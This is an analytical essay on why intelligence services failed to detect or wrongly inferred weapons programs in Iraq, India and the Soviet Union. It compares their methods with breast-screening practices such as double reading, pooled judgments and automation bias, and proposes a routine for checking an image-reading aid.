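The WMD Commission accepted that Iraq's record gave analysts reason for suspicion, but blamed them for letting that suspicion harden until they required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Satellite images from 2001 contradicted an informant code-named Curveball, the source of virtually all the reporting on mobile biological laboratories. Analysts put the discrepancy down to Iraqi deception. They also dismissed as a cover story Iraq's explanation that its aluminium tubes were for rockets. They thus treated evidence against a program as evidence for one, which the limit on clear results rules out.

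Iraq also had trouble showing that it had complied. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up, which he presented as proof of obstruction. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later American military study that concluded this interpretation was mistaken and the order was part of Iraq's effort to clear out what remained of its old programs before inspectors arrived. Since a state can send the same order whether it is clearing out old remnants or destroying evidence of a violation, the intercept should not have changed estimates of Iraq's guilt much.

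The CIA reached a similar view of its own work in a 2006 review. The National Security Archive (2012), a research library that obtains declassified documents, got the review released after almost six years. In it, the CIA faulted its analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism", as that of a paranoid dictatorship. Saddam wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to look strong to his enemies, so he gave up the weapons but left it unclear whether he still had any. Secrecy is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons program than it seems. Argentina also hid an enrichment plant that was probably not meant for weapons.

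Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the case for the American government, is kinder to the analysts. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argues that they made real errors but that their inferences were not unreasonable, and at several points made more sense of the information than the correct answer did. In his view, better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose an analyst first thought it 80% likely that Iraq had kept weapons, and then five independent searches found nothing, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Her estimate should have fallen only to about 70%. She would still have been wrong, but less certain after each search.

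Some analysts did respond to the lack of evidence this way. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the 2002 estimate on Iraq and declined to project a date for the completion of activities "it does not now see happening".

An image-reading aid would have been of little use in Iraq before 1991 or in 2002. Before 1991, it would have needed examples of a program that nobody had found. In 2002, it could have made matters worse. Analysts had seen unusual truck movements at Iraqi ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq had been adding to its chemical stockpile. A reassessment after the war concluded that the movements were unrelated to chemical weapons. Software that correctly flagged the trucks would have seemed to confirm the analysts' mistaken conclusion.

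### India's tests of 1974 and 1998

American and British intelligence failed to foresee India's first nuclear test, although each had warned that it might miss the preparations. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* records that in 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' notice of an atmospheric test and more for a full-scale underground one. It added that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice and probably conceal the preparations for some time. In early 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that India could prepare an underground test without American intelligence noticing, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. Both assessments implied low sensitivity, so ministers and officials who remembered them should not have been reassured by the absence of reports.

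Concealment only partly explains why the United States failed to foresee India's 1974 nuclear test. The American inquiry found that policymakers had given India low priority, that there was "no sense of urgency", and that analysts wrote less and less about India in the 20 months before the test. This looks more like the prevalence effect than successful deception, since people who expect to find nothing look less hard. It is only a resemblance, because we cannot know whether more attentive analysts would have foreseen the test.

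The second surprise shows how acting on one detection can make the next one harder. In late 1995 American agencies noticed signs of test preparations at Pokhran, India's test site, although Burr (2013) reports that the satellite photographs were "as clear as mud". American diplomats protested, and many observers credit them with persuading India not to test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. But India also learned from the protests that its preparations had been visible. American intelligence gave no warning before India carried out a series of tests in May 1998. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau said, "We were all wrong." A New York Times headline suggested that the United States might have helped India hide its activity.

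Recalling a woman after a mammogram doesn't make other women's tumours harder to detect, but confronting a state with evidence of weapons activity can teach it what to hide. Confronting India over its nuclear test preparations in 1995 may still have been worthwhile for the United States, since the detection seems to have delayed the tests by more than two years. But if an intelligence service had measured its ability to detect test preparations in 1995, the figure would have been wrong by 1998, even though the satellites were much the same.

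In the document collection *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, Richelson describes the official explanations for the U.S. failures to predict India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 as strikingly similar. He told the newspaper DNA India that the misses were partly an American failure and partly a success of Indian security. Both causes would lower a detection aid's sensitivity. More attention, or software that monitors a neglected country, could help when analysts have given that country low priority, but neither does much against a state that has learned what others can see.

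### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an offensive program in breach of it for nearly two decades. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military laboratories and a complex of nearly 50 institutes and factories. The complex operated under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of agriculture and health, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization.

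Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, especially after the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. But they learned the program's full scale only from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior manager, left for the United States in 1992. Internal documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders still debated how to keep up the cover-up while the United States and Britain protested.

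An aid that read satellite images could have found all of these institutes and still missed the program. If a pharmaceutical factory and a weapons factory disguised as one are equally likely to trigger a flag, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 1. Better resolution or more training images would not raise the ratio, because the difference lay in what the staff were doing and why, which Pasechnik could explain.

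It is hard to say how badly analysts did before 1989. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose book is the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, learned far more from interviews than from official records, and an unknown number of intelligence reports remain classified.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas also found that false evidence may have contributed to the Soviet biological weapons program that the West later failed to detect. In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert campaign to convince the Soviet Union that the Americans had a secret biological weapons program. They call this a "horrendous mistake". The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, which was part of the motivation for the Soviet program. If Soviet analysts believed the false evidence, they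 wrongly inferred a weapons program, as American analysts did about Iraq in 2002, but in the Soviet case the United States had planted the evidence.

### Fabricated images and documents

Planting evidence once took a covert service and a good deal of work, but generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video, now makes it less work. The IAEA report on its January 2025 workshop warns that this technology enables disinformation "at an unprecedented scale". Parada and colleagues raise the possibility that states will forge satellite images to implicate a rival or to hide their own activities. As an older example of altered pictures, they mention a Swedish state agency that had a government headquarters painted out of aerial photographs.

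In March 2003 the IAEA told the United Nations that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The agency checks information from outsiders, and its former head Mohamed ElBaradei, whom Parada and colleagues quote, wrote that checking can come down to "google searches and common sense". It cannot refuse all such information, because several of its investigations of undeclared nuclear work began with a tip from a third party.

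Common sense may help less against newer fakes. Nico Dekens, a Dutch specialist in open-source intelligence, points out that software now removes the poor grammar, odd formatting and bad pictures that used to give weak material away. In *Evidence Poisoning* (2026), he worries more about clusters of material than about single fakes. An invented claim appears on one account, others repeat it, a low-quality website writes it up, and a search tool attributes it to "several online sources." An analyst who finds all of this counts several sources for a claim that came from one.

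Treating reports from one origin as independent can make a claim seem far more likely than it is. Suppose a claim about a laboratory has a prior chance of 1 in 1,000, and each report of it is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and make the claim about 51% likely. If all five come from one origin, they multiply the odds by only 4, and the claim is about 0.4% likely. An aid that ranks documents by how well they match a topic would put all five near the top of the list, which could make this mistake easier.

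Dekens's examples are invented, and he does not measure how often such material reaches intelligence files. But analysts made the same mistake before the technology existed. The CIA's reports on Iraq often did not make clear whether several of them came from one source or several, and the WMD Commission complained that analysts could not tell corroboration from repetition. In the president's daily briefings, a run of articles on one subject looked like mounting evidence even when they all relied on a single source. Analysts who had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical program also changed their minds when Curveball's stories about biological weapons arrived, reasoning that a state hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

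Jervis observes that deception is fairly easy, and that knowing it is possible makes even accurate information less useful. The Trench's introduction to Dekens's essay describes disputes over chemical attacks in which one side always calls the evidence fabricated. A government exposed by a real photograph can now more plausibly call it fake.

Open-source investigators are adapting. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* recommends more expertise in the local context and methods that others can check. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (2026) describes investigators who now study the bot networks and generative systems themselves. The Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation warns in *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy* (2026) that states will use open sources to mislead each other. Parada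 and colleagues hope that software can learn to recognize manipulated satellite images. As with any detection aid used against an opponent, such software's record on old forgeries would be a poor guide to how well it detects new ones.

### Replies to the argument from concealment

Concealment is easier in some places than in others, and states sometimes agree to make it harder. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found that treaties and inspections helped analysts, who knew where to look when a country refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and used information from IAEA monitoring directly in their assessments of India and Argentina. Inspections also raise sensitivity where satellites cannot, so finding nothing is stronger evidence that no weapons program exists after an inspection than after a satellite photograph.

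The evidence from India and Argentina is mixed. Analysts missed India's 1974 test partly because they trusted its agreements. British intelligence had considered that India might evade safeguards on its Canadian-supplied reactors, but cut that judgment before sharing its assessment with allies. A former official recalled that an American diplomat asked to see a suspicious site in Argentina and left satisfied after the Argentines staged a visit for him. In a later document, the CIA claimed to have known of the enrichment plant since 1981, but its earlier assessments do not mention it. A single visit by a diplomat is a much weaker check than regular inspection with measurements, but the Argentine case shows that seeing a site does not always establish what is there.

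A second reply is that a state has to falsify several kinds of evidence at once. The IAEA's file on each state already contains several kinds, and the 2025 workshop also recommended combining data from different sensors. The gain from combining evidence can be large. Suppose three kinds of evidence each have a sensitivity of only 40% against a state that hides its work, and the same specificity as MASAI. One clear result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, but three together have a ratio of about 0.23, which is nearly as reassuring as a clear mammogram.

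That figure requires the three to fail independently. If a state that defeats one always defeats the others, three clear results are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio stays at 0.6. The actual ratio must lie between these values, and it probably depends on how different the kinds of evidence are. Two satellites that photograph the same roof are nearly one source. A photograph and a uranium sample are much more independent, because a state can prepare for one without being ready for the other. Analysts can also make separate lines of evidence dependent by letting confidence in one prop up another, as with Iraq in 2002.

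Baggage screening also has an adversary, and researchers have still learned a good deal from it. But most of that research used pictures of weapons that nobody had tried to hide from the participants. Participants in Wolfe's experiments missed a little over 40% of rare weapons, whereas undercover testers in 2015 got past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the testers faced a whole checkpoint, not just an X-ray image, but the gap suggests that the experiments understate what a determined opponent can do. With a sensitivity of 3 in 70, a clear result at those checkpoints had a likelihood ratio of at least 0.96, whatever the specificity.

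Airports learned this by sending people to pose as smugglers. An intelligence service could do the same on a modest scale by asking colleagues who don't know the aid's settings to prepare cases meant to mislead it, then counting how many get through. The result would apply only to the tricks those colleagues thought of, and only for a while. India's preparations for a nuclear test were seen in 1995 but missed in 1998, so a service would have to repeat the exercise every year or two, and sooner if a government had just protested about something the aid had found.

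## Second readers in screening and in intelligence

An intelligence service can always find out where two of its analysts disagree, even though it may never learn which of them was right. Most breast screening programmes outside the United States have two readers judge each mammogram, so they collect information on disagreement for every woman screened. Intelligence services mostly ask for second opinions on draft reports about something an analyst has already noticed.

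### Two answers to the same question

Two radiologists look at the same mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman. If they agree, their decision normally stands. If they disagree, an arbitration panel decides, and some programmes also send the panel every suspected cancer, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The second reader knows the first reader's decision in some programmes but not in others.

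In screening, both readers choose between the same two answers, so the screening programme notices every disagreement. But two intelligence analysts who each write a page about a chemical plant can disagree without anyone noticing, for example if one writes that the plant "could support" weapons work and the other that its equipment suits a pesticide maker.

Suppose each reader misses 30% of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same cancer 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they always miss the same cancers, the second reader adds nothing and the pair misses 30%. For the cases in between, let m be the share that each reader misses and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Then

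share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If the correlation between two readers' misses is 0.5, the pair misses 19.5% of targets. Real readers' misses are correlated because a tumour behind dense tissue is hard for every reader to see. The correlation is probably higher in weapons work, since a state that puts a roof over its equipment hides it from both analysts.

False alarms also add up. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and each reader finds 70% of cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of healthy women, with independent errors. When the readers disagree, an arbiter upholds 90% of the real cancers and dismisses 80% of the false alarms.

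| Who decides | Cancers found (of 10) | Healthy women recalled (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 7.0 | 50 |
| Either of two readers can recall | 9.1 | 97 |
| Both readers must agree to recall | 4.9 | 2 |
| Two readers and an arbiter | 8.7 | 21 |

Two readers without an arbiter raise nearly twice as many false alarms as one reader. With a good arbiter, they find more cancers than one reader and recall fewer healthy women. If the arbiter upheld only half of the disputed cancers, the number found would fall to 7, no better than one reader. An intelligence service that adds a second analyst without a good way to settle disagreements could therefore pay for the extra reading without detecting more weapons programs.

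### Pooling more than two readings

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists working alone. A computer repeatedly drew groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined their answers by fixed rules. Under the simplest rule, the group recalled a woman if most of its members would have recalled her. Another rule could require more or fewer votes than a majority. The researchers chose that number using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half.

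On average, one radiologist detected 76.2% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 33.6% of the healthy women. Groups of five detected 86.1% with about the same rate of false alarms. With a higher threshold, groups of five cut false alarms to 22.6% and found as many cancers as one radiologist. The groups also outperformed their best member. Most of the gain came from the first nine readers.

These radiologists recalled a third of the healthy women, compared with 1.5% in MASAI, so they were evidently much more willing to report a cancer in a test than readers are in a clinic. The members of each group also never met, and their judgments were combined statistically. Wolf and colleagues consider this an advantage because people who discuss a case may conform to each other's views, but they could not compare these groups with real consensus meetings using their data.

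*Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, and found that a group outperforms its best member only if the members are about equally accurate. If their abilities differ too much, relying on the best diagnostician works better. A related study by Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, included fingerprint examiners, whose work is closer to an intelligence analyst's. Pooling the judgments of five experts reduced the differences in sensitivity between decision makers by 41% for fingerprints and 52% for breast cancer. An intelligence service that pooled readings would therefore depend less on which analyst happened to get an image.

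A majority vote can be harmful when targets are hard to see. Wolf and colleagues point out that it helps only if each person is right more than half the time. Suppose each of five analysts has a 40% chance of noticing a well-hidden site, with independent errors. A majority will notice it only 32% of the time, less often than one analyst alone. If two votes are enough to report a site, the group will catch it 66% of the time. If each analyst wrongly reports 5% of harmless images, the two-vote rule reduces the false alarm rate to 2.3%. For rare, hidden targets, a service should therefore act on a minority of votes.

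Analysts could also state how confident they are. MindBlog (2017) quotes a study of visual search in large images which found that averaging people's confidence works better than counting votes, because only a few people are expert on each item, and they differ from item to item. If two analysts think it 40% likely that a building is a weapons plant and a third, who once worked in one, thinks it 95% likely, the vote is two to one against, but the average is 58%. The researchers suggested their findings could apply to satellite imagery but did not test this.

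### Seeing the algorithm's answer first

Whether an algorithmic aid works as a second reader depends on when the human sees its answer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. Cases with a top risk score from the software went to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the score. The software could therefore add cases to the meeting but could not influence the first two readings.

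Most aids show their marks while the person is reading. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Sánchez warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

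In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they looked at fewer points per second. If the readers remembered any cases from the first round, that should have helped them in the second. As in Dratsch's experiment, though, the software was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic.

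Taib's figures can be used to estimate how much a second reader adds. Suppose software misses 30% of cancers and its user always confirms the ones it finds. If she reads without seeing the software's marks and finds 71% of the cancers it missed, together they miss 8.7% of all cancers, almost exactly what two independent readers would miss. If she sees the marks first and finds only 39%, together they miss 18.3%. Showing her the marks first therefore reduces the second reader's contribution by nearly half.

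Having people judge a case before they see the software's answer makes them more independent, but it also makes them reject some good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the software, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague.

Making an assessment before seeing the AI's answer does not make an expert's final answer fully independent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, experts who assessed cases first then moved about halfway towards the AI's answer on average, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway may be sensible if the AI is as good as the expert. But if a service kept only the final answers, it could not tell whether an analyst had found something herself or deferred to the software. Keeping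 the first answer as well preserves that information.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed an assessment after seeing the AI's. Some had looked again at something the AI had pointed out, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. If a trainee and the AI are both confident, a colleague may therefore have only one independent opinion to rely on.

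### How intelligence services get a second opinion

Most checks in intelligence work apply to conclusions. For a joint estimate, several agencies comment on a shared draft, and an agency that disagrees can have its dissent printed. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), strategic reports often go to expert peers and then to the author's director, while in operational work specialists in one source pass their work to an all-source analyst. A manager may also appoint a devil's advocate or have two teams study the same question. Analysts also use the structured techniques that the National Research Council wanted tested.

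| Practice | Is the second judgment independent? | Does it cover items that nobody flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination among agencies | Partly, because each agency has its own analysts but all respond to one draft | No |
| Review by peers or a director | No, because reviewers start from the author's conclusion | No |
| Devil's advocacy | No, because the advocate's position is assigned | Only if the advocate searches for missing evidence |
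| Competing teams | Yes, if they work apart and nobody chose them for their views | Only if each team searches the raw material |
| Structured techniques | No, because the same analysts usually apply them | No, though they can prompt a new search |

Competing teams come closest to double reading, but managers can undermine them by choosing members whose views are already known. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, reassess its estimates of Soviet strategic forces. The panel on Soviet intentions was made up of people known for their suspicion of Moscow and reached a more alarming conclusion than the CIA's analysts. Several of its claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. The choice of members had made disagreement likely before anyone read the evidence.

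None of the practices in the table has two people answer the same question about every image. If an aid ranks a building at the bottom of a list and no analyst reads that far, a peer has no draft to review and a devil's advocate has no conclusion to challenge.

### What improved analysts' judgments

Mandel and colleagues tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the best-known structured technique, on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. An analyst using ACH lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This choice does not depend on the evidence in favour of each hypothesis or on how likely each was to begin with.

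The analysts read about a man from an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common 12 traits were in each tribe and which of the traits the man had, and then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Half of the analysts had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, and the others could work as they liked. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

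ACH did not make analysts' estimates more accurate, although those who used it were much better at recognizing which traits were informative. Estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without.

Two simple calculations, made after the analysts had finished, did help. If an analyst's four answers added up to 120%, for example, the researchers subtracted five points from each. Such corrections reduced the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 reduced the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging required only two or three analysts.

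The 61% figure overstates how much the analysts knew collectively. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for each tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, less than the average analyst's error even after the correction. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did. The better evidence is that averaging made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes more accurate, which it did not do for random numbers. The task was also much simpler than real intelligence work, because the evidence was complete and nobody was lying.

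The experiment still suggests a form of double reading for judgments about states that takes little effort. Three analysts could each write down a probability before reading anyone's draft, and someone could average the three. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of a classified American prediction market, in which analysts' pooled forecasts were substantially more accurate than those produced in the usual way. This was true even though participants could see the pooled forecast as they went, so their judgments were not independent.

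### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employ centrifuge specialists, soon disagreed. Its analysts thought the tubes too narrow and too thick-walled to make good centrifuges, and noted that Iraq had used tubes of the same size and alloy for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The WMD Commission and a 2004 Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report both examined what followed.

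The people best qualified to judge the tubes had therefore given a second opinion more than a year before the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. The estimate recorded that the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes, but reported that most agencies regarded Iraq's efforts to get them as compelling evidence of a revived nuclear program. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

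In screening, a disagreement stops the process until someone settles it. Here, the agencies recorded the disagreement in a document written in a few weeks and went ahead without settling it. The view of the majority of agencies then outweighed the specialists', although Kurvers and colleagues' results suggest relying on the best judge when abilities differ widely.

The majority's opinions were also less independent than their number suggested. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was supposed to have expertise in conventional weapons, advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. The WMD Commission called this a serious lapse, because rockets from other countries, including an American one, used similar material. Agencies that relied on the Army's advice repeated its mistake. The CIA also had contractors review the question, but according to the Senate committee,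 they worked from material the CIA gave them and did not consult the Department of Energy.

Better arbitration might not have changed the estimate's main conclusion. The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes but still agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. Only the State Department's bureau dissented on both points. But settling the dispute over the tubes would have removed what the other agencies treated as their strongest physical evidence, and comparing the tubes with the rockets could have settled it.

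### Will colleagues catch the false alarms?

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to accept more false alarms, counting on an analyst's colleagues to dismiss them. This works only if the analyst doubts the algorithm's flag, asks a colleague about it, and gets an answer that the flag has not influenced.

The evidence on whether people doubt an aid's mistakes is discouraging. The novices in Sandia's cooling tower experiment often accepted wrong boxes, and anyone who accepts a box has no reason to consult a colleague. The veterinary radiologists who judged first were more willing to overrule the software but less willing to ask for help. Suppose an aid raises 100 false alarms, analysts refer the 60 they doubt to a colleague, and the colleague dismisses 80% of those. Then 52 false alarms remain, the 40 that nobody doubted and the 12 that the colleague wrongly accepted. A colleague who never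 erred would still leave 40.

The evidence on colleagues is better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weakened, bulging arteries) in brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Of the healthy mammograms that the software wrongly marked, Taib's readers cleared 39% with AI and 21% without. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the journal version of that study concluded that readers may dismiss false marks. But each group of aneurysm readers made only 30 such readings, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions.

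Sandia's expectation is therefore reasonable when a specialist in the object is available and there are few flags. It is weak for unusual equipment, because the colleague may know no more than the person asking, and the tubes show that even an office with the right specialty can give bad advice. Referral also does not help find targets that the aid missed.

### A possible routine

A service could adopt the useful parts of double reading without reading everything twice. In the earlier example of 100,000 images a year with 100 targets, the aid flags 1,579 images, about 80 of them correctly. Reading only the flagged images once, at three minutes each, takes 79 hours. Having two people read all 100,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time analysts.

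In the cheaper version, an analyst reads the 1,579 flagged images mixed with 1,579 unflagged ones chosen at random, with nothing to show which are which. She records an answer for each image before seeing whether the software flagged it. A second analyst separately reads the same unflagged images. An arbiter settles their disagreements without knowing who gave which answer, and someone records the outcome and the reason.

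| Extra work each year | Hours |
|---|---|
| First analyst reads 1,579 unflagged images | 79 |
| Second analyst reads the same images | 79 |
| Arbiter spends 20 minutes on each of about 150 disagreements | 50 |
| One-minute notes on about 1,500 overruled flags | 25 |
| Total | 233 |

The work would take one person about six weeks. The number of disagreements is calculated by assuming that each analyst wrongly reports 5% of harmless images and that their errors are unrelated. The notes have to be short because targets are so rare that analysts should overrule about 95% of the flags. Holding a consensus meeting for each one, as in screening, would be impossible.

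The random sample would rarely find a missed target. The aid missed about 20 among more than 98,000 unflagged images, so a sample of 1,579 would contain one about every three years. The service could find more by taking part of the sample from images that scored just below the aid's threshold. If half of the missed targets were among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged images, a sample of 1,579 from that group would contain about three a year. But sites that a state has hidden well will score far below the threshold, so part of the sample should stay random.

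The service should also plant images of known sites among the unflagged ones, as airports do with pictures of weapons. With 40 planted images a year, it could estimate how many targets its analysts miss in images the software did not flag, and analysts would have a reason to keep searching. It could also calculate the correlation r between the two analysts' misses, which would show how much the second reading adds. If r were close to 1, the service could drop the second analyst and save 79 hours, plus most of the arbiter's time.

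The evidence for the parts of this routine varies. Screening programmes have used double reading for decades, and airports plant false targets every day. Medical experiments have tested judging before seeing the software's answer, with mixed results, and the West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice. A written record of disagreements has the least support. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends writing one line each time the doctor overrules the model or the reverse. He expects a year of these notes to show where a tool fails in a particular department, but he cites no test. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any part of the routine with people who search for weapons programs.
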